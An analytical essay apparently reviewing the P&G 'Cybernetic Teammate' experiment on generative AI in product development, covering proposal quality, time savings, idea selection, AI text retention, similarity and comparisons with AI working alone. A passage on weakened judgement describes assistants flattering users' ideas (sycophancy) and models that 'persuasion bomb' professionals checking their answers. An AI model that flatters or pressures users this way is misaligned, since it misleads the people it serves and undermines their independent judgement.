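**Among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not score higher.** This suggests that evaluators did not simply like long proposals, but very few people without AI wrote anything as long as a typical AI proposal. The standard errors imply that lengths in these groups had an SD of about 220 words, so an 886-word proposal would be more than two SDs above average. The lack of a link between length and quality from 300 to 600 words is limited evidence about how evaluators respond to 900. Evaluators may also respond differently to extra length in AI proposals, because a person who writes more may be rambling, while an assistant tends to produce orderly text at any length.

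Typing errors did not explain the effect, so it is unlikely that evaluators were just marking down careless writing. But they may still have been influenced by polish, since a proposal without errors can be less clearly organised, less confident in tone or less persuasive than one written by a chatbot.

**The five short ideas people wrote before each proposal were also better on average when they used AI.** This is the most convincing of the three replies because the advantage appeared before anyone expanded an idea into a long document. It does not remove the problem entirely, since participants could also use the assistant to word the short ideas.

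The lengths are some further evidence that evaluators did not simply prefer long text. AI added about as many words for individuals (505) as for teams (513), but its estimated effect on quality was more than twice as large for individuals. If evaluators gave extra marks for length alone, the two quality gains should have been similar. This argument is weak because the team comparison is imprecise. Length cannot explain the benefit of a human teammate, because teams without AI wrote only about 30 words more than individuals without it.

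The feasibility ratings, the only ones that did not clearly improve with AI, are harder to interpret. If polished writing had created a generally favourable impression, it would probably have raised feasibility along with novelty, impact and business potential. But the proposal form had questions about the critical work and resources required, so if the extra 500 words had contained better planning, feasibility should have improved too. AI may have made the ideas more attractive without making them easier to carry out.

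Adjusting the quality scores for length would not settle the question, because AI causes the extra length and some of the added text may contain useful detail. The adjustment could therefore remove part of a real improvement. A better test would be to have an editor rewrite every proposal in the same style and at the same length before new evaluators score it. If proposals made with AI still scored higher, the advantage would have to come from the ideas.

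### How much time did AI save?

The working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports time savings of 16.4% for individuals with AI and 12.7% for teams with AI. The researchers' statistical model implies much larger savings, about 31% and 27%, based on coefficients of −0.366 and −0.318. The model uses the natural logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of a few very long sessions.

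Coefficients in a logarithmic model need to be converted to percentages. After conversion, the model implies that AI cut typical working time by about 31% for individuals (1 − e^(−0.366) = 0.31) and 27% for teams (1 − e^(−0.318) = 0.27).

The two sets of figures probably differ because they use different averages. The logarithmic model compares geometric means, which give less weight to very long sessions. For sessions of 10, 10 and 80 minutes, the ordinary mean is 33 minutes and the geometric mean is 20. The 16.4% and 12.7% appear to compare ordinary means. If AI shortened most sessions but some people still had very long conversations with the assistant, the ordinary mean would fall by less than the geometric mean. Rounding cannot explain the gap between 31% and 16.4%, because the 95% interval for the individuals' saving in the logarithmic model runs from about 20% to 40%.

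The control group's geometric mean was about 25 minutes. Combining it with the coefficients gives an approximate typical time for each condition:

| Condition | Typical time on the task | Total working time, counting each person |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Team without AI | 26 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Individual with AI | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Team with AI | 19 minutes | 37 minutes |

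An individual with AI used about a third as much working time as a team of two without it to produce a proposal of roughly comparable quality. Most of that saving comes from having one person on the task instead of two. These figures exclude the hour of AI training. AI saved a typical individual about 8 minutes, so it would take around eight tasks of this kind to recover that hour.

Dominguez's trade press article, *P&G, Harvard Study Says Gen AI Gets CPG Teams Working 12% Faster*, reported that teams with AI were about 12% faster than teams without it ("CPG" stands for consumer packaged goods). The working paper's 12.7% figure compares teams with AI to individuals without it. The mistake makes little practical difference, because teams and individuals without AI took about the same time.

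Ayoubi and colleagues had registered time as a secondary outcome before they saw the results. They dropped the time savings from the journal article's results and also changed the conclusion they had drawn from them. They had described the "increased speed and comprehensiveness" of work with AI in the working paper, and they changed this to "increased quality and comprehensiveness" in the article.

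## Did AI help people find and recognise the best ideas?

Participants with AI wrote better ideas on average, but they were probably worse than teams without AI at choosing which of their ideas to develop. The improvement in the ideas outweighed the weaker choices, so participants with AI still developed better ideas than people without it. Teams with AI also wrote the most proposals rated in the top 10%, although the numbers are too small to show that AI and teamwork are especially powerful together.

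### A model of how good ideas emerge

A company looking for a new product usually needs only one or two outstanding ideas and can discard the rest. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) argues that most organisations would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 good ones. It treats each idea as a random draw from a range of possible quality. The quality of the idea a company chooses then depends on how many ideas people produce, how good the ideas are on average, how widely their quality varies, and how well people can tell the good ones from the bad.

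If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of five ideas will on average be 1.16 SD better than a typical idea, and the best of twenty will be 1.87 SD better. A wider spread in quality also helps, because it makes the best idea better, and the worst idea does no harm if nobody develops it. These gains depend on someone recognising the best idea.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* adapts this model to the P&G experiment. It holds the number of ideas at five and adds another factor, execution, which is how well participants turned the chosen idea into a proposal. The limit of five applied to submitted ideas, so someone with AI could ask for 20 titles, as one of the suggested prompts did, and submit the best five. A higher average among the submitted ideas could therefore come partly from having more ideas to pick from.

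The invented example below shows how having better ideas can make up for being worse at choosing among them. Scores are out of 10, and the chances of choosing the best idea are close to those in the experiment. In the example, people who miss their best idea pick one of the other four at random.

| | Scores of the five ideas | Average | Chance of choosing the best | Expected score of the chosen idea |
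|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 50% | 5.75 |
| With AI | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 37% | 6.43 |

AI adds one point to every idea in this example. The weaker choice lowers the expected score by about 0.3 points, because a person with AI who chose the best idea half the time would expect a score of 6.75. The net gain is about 0.7 points. If AI had added only 0.3 points to each idea, the weaker choice would have cancelled the whole benefit.

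Poor selection can erase much or all of the advantage of having better ideas. Girotra and colleagues asked 44 students to invent products in groups of four. Each group worked once as a team for 30 minutes, and once in a "hybrid" format in which members spent the first ten minutes alone. The hybrid format produced about 28 ideas per group, compared with 12 for the team format, and its five best ideas scored 0.85 points higher for business value on a 10-point scale. But when groups picked their own top five, their choices from the hybrid format scored no better than their choices from the team format. On a second measure, how likely students were to buy the product, the hybrid format's advantage was 0.90 points for the five best ideas but only 0.32 for the five that groups picked.

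### What AI changed at each stage

The journal article's analysis of the separate stages, which was not one of the main questions in the registered plan, produced four results:

- The average quality of the five ideas was higher in both conditions with AI.
- The gap in quality between a participant's best and worst ideas was very similar in all four conditions.
- Teams without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% in the conditions with AI.
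- The ideas that people with AI chose were nevertheless better than those that people without AI chose.

The researchers conclude that AI worked as "a quality amplifier rather than a decision enhancer". The gap between people's best and worst ideas was similar with and without AI, which supports the "quality amplifier" part. If AI had improved only the weakest ideas, the gap would have narrowed. It seems to have improved strong and weak ideas by about the same amount.

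Proposals made with AI resembled each other more, even though the gap in quality was similar. Five ideas can differ widely in quality and still closely resemble what other participants wrote.

The researchers' analysis also ends with the chosen idea, and they do not separately estimate how much AI helped people develop that idea into a proposal. They write that AI's benefits came mainly from generating better ideas "rather than improving selection accuracy". The data support that comparison between generating and selecting ideas, but they do not show whether AI helped more with the ideas or with the writing that followed.

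The scores for the ideas are another source of uncertainty. The 550 individuals and teams wrote about 2,750 ideas. The researchers describe in detail how evaluators scored the 550 proposals, but not who scored the ideas or how many ratings each idea received. This omission affects the results on selection most, because identifying the best idea from each individual or team requires ranking all five accurately.

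### How much worse were people with AI at choosing?

Participants with AI chose the best of five ideas 37% of the time (95% confidence interval about 31% to 43%), clearly more often than the 20% expected from picking at random. The 95% confidence interval for teams without AI was about 41% to 59%.

The researchers do not report a statistical test of the 13-point gap. An approximate interval follows from the percentages and the size of each group:

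- **Teams without AI compared with everyone with AI:** 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 24.
- **Teams without AI compared with teams with AI:** 13 points, with an interval from about 1 to 25.

Both intervals only just exclude zero. The published percentages are approximate, and if the true figures were 49% and 38%, the interval for the comparison between teams would include zero. The researchers also drew attention to the highest of four rates after seeing the results. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, so one fairly large gap could easily arise by chance. The finding is plausible and worth testing again, but it is not well established.

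The evidence about individuals is weaker still. The researchers chart the rate for individuals without AI but give no figure for it in the text. They describe teams without AI as the best at choosing, and people without AI as generally better than people with it, which puts individuals without AI somewhere between 37% (individuals with AI) and 50% (teams without AI). With about 155 people in each group, a difference between individuals with and without AI would need to be around 11 points to be statistically significant, so the rate without AI would have to be 48% or more. If it was lower, the experiment did not show that AI makes a person working alone worse at choosing.

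The 13-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of AI's effect on individuals, because it compares individuals who had AI with people who had a colleague but no AI.

Errors in the idea scores could bias the gap in either direction. If a participant picks the idea that really is best but the evaluators happen to score another one higher, the analysis would count that as a mistake. Such errors pull every group's rate towards 20% and make real differences look smaller. But if a chatbot's fluent wording makes a participant's ideas harder for evaluators to tell apart, the errors would be larger in the conditions with AI. People with AI would then appear to choose badly even if their judgement had not changed.

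The strong result for teams without AI also differs from what Girotra and colleagues found. In their experiment, at least 20 business students rated the value of each idea. The correlation between these ratings and a group's own ranking was 0.16 for hybrid groups and 0.08 for teams. Rankings that people made alone were more accurate than either. The groups in that experiment had a harder task, ranking the top five of a dozen or more ideas, and they were students working in fours. A pair of professionals from different departments may be better at spotting each other's mistakes. Still, the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that discussion generally helps people judge their own ideas.

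### Why might AI weaken people's judgement?

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the researchers offer several explanations for the weaker choices, and the experiment tested none of them.

Language models tend to agree with their users and praise their work, a behaviour known as sycophancy. An assistant might call an idea promising when a colleague might object that it has failed before. If the assistant praises every idea, its praise doesn't help the user choose between them, and it may make a weak idea the user already likes look better than it is.

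People who rely on a capable system may put in less effort and stop checking its work. The researchers cite *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters who used AI.

People who think up an idea have usually considered why it might work. If they accept one from an AI assistant instead, they may understand it less well and have more trouble seeing its flaws.

People with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10% (p < 0.05). This is some evidence against the idea that the assistant's praise inflated their confidence, since inflated confidence should have made them more likely to expect a high rank. The evidence is indirect, because a participant could be too sure of an idea when choosing it and still doubt the finished proposal after submitting it.

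The researchers describe this result as a disconnect between actual and perceived performance, since proposals made with AI scored higher. Low confidence may have been more reasonable than that suggests. Participants had to compare themselves with others without knowing that some had no AI. Anyone who assumed everybody had the same assistant had no reason to expect an advantage from it. Participants may also have felt that the assistant deserved part of the credit. The survey answers do not show which of these reasons mattered.

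It is also possible, as the researchers point out, that participants did not use the assistant when choosing an idea. The researchers could check this in their records of every prompt and response and their transcripts of the teams' conversations. If flattery was the cause, selection accuracy should be lowest among people who asked the assistant for its opinion and received praise. If people with AI chose poorly even when they never asked, weaker ownership or less effort would be a more likely cause.

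### What happens when AI gives an opinion on ideas?

Studies show that AI advice can change people's decisions when they evaluate ideas, though not always in the direction one would expect if AI tended to flatter. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds entrepreneurs working on social problems. Charles Ayoubi, one of the P&G researchers, was a co-author. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition, deciding whether each was good enough for the next round.

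In the experiment's three conditions, screeners worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with a written explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these conditions.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Written explanations did not change how often screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation when it rested on objective criteria, which they could check against the facts. On subjective criteria, which are matters of personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with an explanation. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as volunteers.

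Lane and colleagues stress that a language model's explanation is plausible text and does not reveal how the model reached its recommendation. A confident paragraph about why an entry lacks originality can therefore persuade a screener without containing any real evidence. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who looked more closely at a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with an explanation. This is consistent with the view that careful checking protects people's judgement, but the researchers did not assign anyone to check more carefully, so screeners who already disagreed may simply have clicked more.

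The competition entries had no correct answers, so the study measures how often people followed the AI, not how often they were right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about the consequences in a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They report evidence that the AI's explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions".

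These results support the P&G researchers' general concern that AI can weaken independent judgement, but they do not explain the 13-point gap. The screeners judged other people's work and received an explicit verdict on every entry, whereas P&G's participants judged ideas they had helped to write, perhaps often without asking for a verdict. The AI at MIT Solve also made people harsher, while a flattering assistant would have made them more lenient.

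The P&G researchers also cite *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a 2025 working paper by Randazzo and colleagues about professionals who "get persuasion bombed" when they try to check a language model's answers. This too differs from flattery, because the model defends its own idea rather than praising the user's. Persuasion would be the more relevant risk if the ideas came mostly from the assistant.

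### Did teams with AI produce more exceptional proposals?

P&G cares most about the few best proposals, so the researchers counted how many from each condition had quality scores in the top 10%. They report the results as percentages, which correspond to the following counts:

| Condition | Proposals in the top 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 9 of 154 | 5.8% |
| Team without AI | 11 of 115 | 9.6% |
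| Individual with AI | 12 of 155 | 7.7% |
| Team with AI | 19 of 126 | 15.1% |

The counts add up to 51 instead of 55, probably because of tied scores at the cut-off.

Teams with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely than the control group to reach the top 10% (95% interval about 2 to 16 points). Their rate was 2.6 times the control group's, which the researchers round to "roughly three times". The interval for that ratio runs from about 1.2 to 5.5, so the true advantage could be small or very large. If three of these teams' 19 proposals in the top 10% had scored slightly lower, the difference from the control group would no longer have been statistically significant.

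In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the researchers go further and write of a "unique synergy" between human collaboration and AI. The relevant comparisons for that claim are with the two conditions that had either a teammate or AI:

- **Teams with AI compared with teams without it:** 5.5 points higher (p = 0.190).
- **Teams with AI compared with individuals with it:** 7.3 points higher (p = 0.061).

Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, but the second gives some reason to think that people with AI are more likely to write an exceptional proposal if they also work with a colleague.

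For synergy, the combined benefit of AI and a teammate has to exceed the sum of their separate benefits. In the control group, 5.8% of proposals reached the top 10%. A teammate alone added 3.7 percentage points, and AI alone added 1.9. If these benefits had added up, about 11.4% of teams with AI would have reached the top 10%, or 14 proposals. In fact 19 did, a difference of about five proposals, or 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to 14. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence that AI and teamwork strengthen each other in this way.

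The spread of scores helps explain why individuals with AI wrote so few top proposals even though their average score was almost as high as that of teams with AI. The published standard errors imply a spread of about 0.85 SD for individuals with AI and 1.02 SD for teams with AI, and a narrower spread means fewer proposals far above the average. If scores followed a bell curve with these averages and spreads, about 8% of individuals with AI and 12.5% of teams with AI would reach the top 10%, which is not far from the actual shares. AI may have helped people working alone avoid weak proposals more than it helped them write exceptional ones, though the difference in spread could also be partly due to chance.

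Comparing one team with one individual also ignores that a team uses two people. Research on brainstorming usually compares a team with the same number of people working separately. Two individuals with AI would write two proposals, each with a 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%. If the two results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or about 15%, the same as the rate for a team of two with AI. However, the company would have to read twice as many proposals, and someone would still have to recognise the better one.

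## How much of the work was the AI's?

Many participants with AI submitted proposals made up mostly of sentences the assistant had written. How much those people added is unknown, because evaluators did not score any proposals that the AI wrote by itself. Other experiments that include this comparison find that people usually do better with AI than without it, but often no better than the AI alone.

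### How much AI text did people keep?

The researchers calculated a retention rate for each proposal, the share of its sentences that were at least 90% similar to text the AI wrote. Sentences from a participant's initial prompts did not count, so pasting in the business problem did not raise the rate.

Most retention rates were high. According to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a "substantial proportion" of individuals and teams submitted text that was more than 75% AI-written, while a smaller group kept none of the AI's text. The researchers chart the distribution but do not give exact shares. They believe people who kept nothing used the assistant to brainstorm or check ideas, though some may have hardly used it.

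The retention rate measures wording, which can be a poor guide to who did the thinking. A chemist might type a rough idea for a refill pack and ask the assistant to write it up. The rate would be close to 100%, although the idea was the chemist's. Someone else might take the assistant's idea and rewrite every sentence, which would give a rate of zero.

### What do the prompts show?

The working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* argues that people who kept a lot of AI text were not simply copying and pasting. Participants who kept at least some AI text wrote 18.7 prompts on average, and those whose text was wholly AI-written wrote 23.9. The journal article repeats the argument without these numbers.

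The prompt counts show that people did not just paste in the problem and submit the first answer. They are weaker evidence that people contributed ideas, because a prompt can correct a mistake about packaging costs or just ask for a shorter version. People who wanted the assistant to write everything also needed it to produce five ideas and all five parts of the proposal, so a high count could mean that they delegated more.

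A typical individual with AI spent about 18 minutes on the task, so the average of 18.7 prompts would be roughly one a minute, which leaves little time to read long answers closely. The typical pace may have been slower, because a few very long conversations could have raised the average.

Only 38% of participants with AI used the prompts the researchers suggested. Their proposals were as good as those of participants who wrote their own prompts, and both groups did better than participants without AI. The researchers conclude that the benefits came from "authentic, self-directed collaboration" and did not depend on particular prompting techniques.

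That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants chose whether to use the suggested prompts, and less confident users may have relied on them more. If so, the prompts could have helped by bringing weaker users up to the level of the rest. The comparison is also imprecise. If 38% of the 281 proposals made with AI came from people who used the suggested prompts, the margin of error would be about 0.22 SD, nearly as large as the benefit of a human teammate.

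### How do researchers measure similarity?

The researchers also used embeddings to compare the content of the proposals. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the smaller the angle between two arrows, the closer the texts are in meaning.

Cosine similarity turns that angle into a number. It is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

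*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three products for students: a book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose there are only two, one for how much a product is about comfortable reading and one for how much it is about carrying things. The invented values are (10, 1) for the book holder, (9, 2) for the laptop riser and (1, 10) for the strap.

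To find the similarity, multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

| Pair | Calculation | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book holder and laptop riser | (10×9 + 1×2) / (10.05 × 9.22) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Book holder and strap | (10×1 + 1×10) / (10.05 × 10.05) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Laptop riser and strap | (9×1 + 2×10) / (9.22 × 10.05) | 0.31 | 0.69 |

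The two reading stands are almost identical by this measure, and the strap is far from both. The average over all pairs measures how varied a whole collection is.

### How similar were the proposals?

Proposals made with AI resembled one another more than proposals made without it did. To help interpret this, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same problems without human guidance. Its answers were much more alike than the proposals from people who used AI. The researchers describe this prompting as iterative in the working paper's main text, but write in a footnote that there were "no additional iterations".

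The researchers took the difference as a sign that people "meaningfully shape and contextualize AI suggestions". People clearly made the proposals more varied, but not necessarily by adding expertise. Terwiesch and colleagues made GPT-4o's ideas more varied just by putting randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, into the prompts. They also found that the ideas were much less varied when each was requested in a separate session. If the P&G researchers collected their AI-only answers this way, the method would explain some of the tight clustering.

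The working paper also describes the AI-aided proposals as closer to the human-only ones than to the AI's own answers. But its chart shows how much proposals varied within each condition. Two sets of proposals can be equally varied and contain completely different ideas, so the chart does not establish whose ideas the AI-aided proposals resembled.

The journal article leaves out the AI-only answers and reports the similarity result only in an endnote. In the main text, the researchers discuss the spread of quality instead.

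### Why should a company care about variety?

How much a set of ideas varies in content is separate from how much it varies in quality. A hundred proposals could all be for a trial-size pack and still range from excellent to hopeless.

A company collecting hundreds of proposals benefits from a wide spread of quality, which makes the best proposal better, as in Girotra and colleagues' model. It also benefits from variety, which protects it when an entire approach fails, for example because shops refuse to stock small packs. Suppose each of ten proposals has a 5% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% if they are versions of one idea that succeed or fail together.

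Evaluators who score proposals one at a time can easily miss similarities between them. They may find each proposal new compared with what is already in the shops, even if fifty other participants suggested the same thing. AI could therefore raise the novelty ratings at P&G while making the proposals more alike.

Terwiesch and colleagues found the same combination when they compared 200 product ideas that MBA students had written in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 wrote by itself. The spread of quality was about the same for both, but the average similarity was 0.22 for the students' ideas and between 0.41 and 0.43 for GPT-4's. When the researchers had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas, at least 80% of the difference remained, so most of it came from the content and not from GPT-4's writing style.

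The P&G researchers do not report a similar check, so the greater length or the style of proposals made with AI could account for some of their similarity. Still, the finding fits earlier experiments. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined such experiments and found that people's ideas were 0.86 SD less varied when they used AI, though that estimate is based on only six results.

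### Which condition was missing?

The P&G experiment measured what AI added to a person's work. Measuring the person's contribution would have required a fifth condition in which the AI worked alone and the same evaluators scored its proposals.

An AI-only condition could have supported very different conclusions, depending on its score. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 SD above the control group. If AI alone had scored 0.10 SD above it, the person would have added 0.27 SD. If AI alone had also scored 0.37, the person would have added nothing to average quality, and if it had scored 0.60, people would have made the AI's work worse on average. High retention rates are compatible with all three results.

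An AI-only condition would have been easy to add because it needed no extra participants. The researchers already had GPT-4o's answers to the same problems, but they report no quality scores for them. They could still ask new evaluators to score AI-only proposals alongside the original 550.

Human evaluators would be important for an AI-only comparison, because an AI judge could distort the results. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals by people working with AI to proposals by people working with each other. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, gave the proposals made with AI higher scores, but a human panel saw little or no advantage.

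The result would also depend on how the AI is used when it works alone. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, tested both single answers from GPT-4 and answers that two copies of it criticised and revised over about four rounds. The comparison group was 102 pairs of people from a UK university's participant pool, who chatted online about problems such as how to save water. Trained judges rated the single GPT-4 answers as more creative than the human pairs' answers on two of three tasks, and the answers from two copies as more creative on all three.

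These results make it plausible that GPT-4 alone would have matched the P&G teams that worked without AI. But the tasks required answers of 50 to 100 words and no specialist knowledge, while P&G's staff worked on problems from their own business units. Luan and colleagues also had no condition in which people worked with AI, so they could not measure what a person adds either.

The comparison with the students' product ideas supports the same conclusion. Potential customers rated their chance of buying GPT-4's products at 46% to 49% on average, compared with 40% for the students' products. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Better writing does not seem to explain the difference, because having GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas did not significantly change their ratings.

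### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. It covers 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI and gives differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations like the P&G results:

- **People with AI compared with people alone:** 0.53 SD better (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61).
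- **People with AI compared with the better of people alone and AI alone:** 0.35 SD worse (interval 0.18 to 0.52 worse).

P&G's 0.37 SD gain for individuals is comparable to the first result. The experiment did not test AI alone, so it has no equivalent of the second result, which comes from only 54 experiments that did.

The second comparison is demanding because it picks the winner after the results are in, so the winner may partly have been lucky. If people and AI were equally good and an experiment had 50 results for each, luck alone would raise the winning average by about 0.08 SD. That is too little to explain a 0.35 SD shortfall. Removing experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20 SD.

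AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the meta-analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They warn that the agents may have missed some studies or misread the designs of others. Their 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern.

The average may not apply to product development. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, but that the two performed similarly on creation tasks, such as writing. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that content creation was an exception in the 2024 analysis because combining people and AI improved results. P&G's task involved both creating ideas and choosing among them.

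Some of the clearest direct comparisons between AI alone and people using AI come from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials in which doctors used AI to diagnose or treat patients, and doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of them. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), an orthopaedic AI system scored 82.1% on open-ended questions about managing patients' care. Doctors scored between 58% and 68% without it, depending on their experience, and between 73% and 76% with it. They would have scored higher still by accepting all of its answers.

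People do add something in other settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team and slightly more than a third for people alone. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI systems' suggestions, so a team can use mostly AI answers and still benefit from human judgement. The same could be true of P&G participants who kept nearly all of the assistant's text, although people with AI at P&G seemed worse at choosing among their ideas.

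The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) also reports that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone in a data science competition. The people decided when a result was not good enough, worked out why, and told the AI what to try next. Competitors chose their own methods, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

### What do stronger models change?

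Models have improved a great deal since the 2024 experiment. A stronger assistant would probably raise the scores of individuals working with AI, but it would also raise the score of AI alone. The person's contribution could therefore shrink even as the proposals got better.

The 2024 meta-analysis gives some support for this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, people and AI together did 0.46 SD better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The comparisons are between different experiments, so they do not prove that improving the AI causes the loss. They suggest that results from 2024 may overstate what a person adds to a current model's work.

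Stronger models do not necessarily produce more varied ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested models released up to February 2025, and most produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but none matched the students. One of the newer models, o3-mini, produced less varied ideas than GPT-4 because it kept suggesting desk organisers. Mixing ideas from four companies' models brought variety up to about the students' level, but P&G's participants did not have that option.

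The case for human contribution is strongest where people have information the model lacks. P&G's staff may know which ideas the company has already rejected, or which ingredients a factory cannot handle. That knowledge improves a proposal only if they put it into the conversation or use it to reject the assistant's suggestions. The researchers have records of prompts and team discussions that could show how often participants did so, but have not published such an analysis.

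## Did AI bridge the gap between technical and commercial staff?

R&D and commercial staff wrote more similar proposals when they used AI, but the experiment did not test whether either group learned about the other's field. The results give little support to the related claim that AI made up for inexperience in product development, because inexperienced staff working alone without AI already did about as well as experienced staff. In a separate trial at a consulting firm, people with ChatGPT did much better at unfamiliar work, but they showed no sign of knowing more than others when they had to answer questions without it.

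### How technical were the proposals?

Evaluators rated how technical each proposal was on a scale of 1 to 7, where a new toothpaste formula would rate high and an advertising campaign low. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to write more technical proposals and commercial staff more commercial ones. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that this distinction "disappears" among those working alone with AI.

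The researchers show the result in a pair of charts and give no averages or statistical test, although it answers one of the two main questions in their registered plan. The charts compare about 93 R&D and 61 commercial staff without AI, and about 92 and 63 with it. With groups this size, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is roughly 0.32 standard deviations, so a true gap of up to that size could remain even if the two professions had identical average ratings with AI.

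In the working paper's text, higher values on the chart mean more commercial ideas, but in the caption they mean more technical ones. The researchers corrected the text in the journal article, and the finding is the same in both versions.

Quality scores did not vary significantly with how technical a proposal was. The researchers take this as a sign that the shift towards the middle did not make proposals worse. The scores also give no reason to think balanced proposals were better, so the shift probably explains little of AI's effect on quality.

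A rating in the middle of the scale is also ambiguous. A proposal for a refill pack might get a 4 because it covers both the new seal and the marketing plan in detail, or because it is vague about both. Separate ratings for technical and commercial depth would distinguish these cases. The feasibility ratings did not improve, as they might have if AI had given commercial staff sound technical knowledge.

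### Did teams without AI lean to one side?

The researchers report that proposals from teams without AI had a "clear bimodal distribution" of technicality, with one peak at the technical end and another at the commercial end, while proposals from teams with AI had a single peak. They base this on the bimodality coefficient, which was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it.

Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula:

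BC = (m₃² + 1) / (m₄ + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here n is the number of proposals and m₃ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The excess kurtosis, m₄, compares the weight of the tails with those of a bell curve. Two separate peaks make it strongly negative, because few values lie far outside them. In a large sample, the last part of the formula is close to 3, which gives these reference points:

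| Distribution | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Uniform (completely flat) | 0 | −1.2 | 0.555 |
| Two equal spikes | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Researchers usually treat a bimodality coefficient above 0.555, roughly the value a flat distribution would produce, as a sign of two peaks. The coefficient for teams without AI was less than 0.01 above that benchmark, which is weak evidence of two clusters.

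The coefficient can also rise for reasons unrelated to the number of peaks. Pfister and colleagues show that a lopsided distribution with one peak can score higher than one that clearly has two. If the ratings of teams with AI were symmetrical, and those of teams without AI had the same kurtosis but a moderate skewness of 0.42, the coefficient for teams without AI would be 0.564 even without a second peak.

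The coefficient has no standard significance test. A large-sample approximation suggests that if both sets of ratings came from the same flat distribution, their coefficients would differ by 0.082 or more about one time in ten. Pfister and colleagues recommend adding the dip test, which checks whether a distribution departs from a single peak. The P&G researchers do not report a dip test.

"The Cybernetic Teammate" suggests that the clusters reflected "the more influential team member" and that AI reduced this dominance. However, the profession of the person sharing the screen made no significant difference, which counts against a simple version of that explanation. The four business units also worked on different problems, some of which may have needed more technical answers than others. Transcripts of the teams' conversations could show whether one person usually dominated.

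In the article's discussion section, the researchers describe the same teams differently. They write that teams without AI produced "more balanced solutions", and that individuals with AI achieved a similar balance. Both descriptions can be true only if "balanced" refers to the average across teams. Two teams with ratings of 2 and 6 have the same average as two teams with ratings of 4, but only the second pair wrote balanced proposals. If teams without AI did split into those with mainly technical proposals and those with mainly commercial ones, most of them had not combined the two kinds of expertise, so an individual with AI had less teamwork to reproduce.

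### Did AI make up for a lack of experience?

The researchers also compared core-job employees, who regularly develop new products, with colleagues who do so less often. They conclude that AI can "effectively substitute" for the expertise and guidance of a teammate who knows the task. The table shows each group's average quality score, calculated from their results, in SDs from the average of all individuals without AI:

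| Condition | Core-job employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| Team without AI | 0.319 | 0.014 |
| Individual with AI | 0.443 | 0.315 |
| Team with AI | 0.407 | 0.321 |

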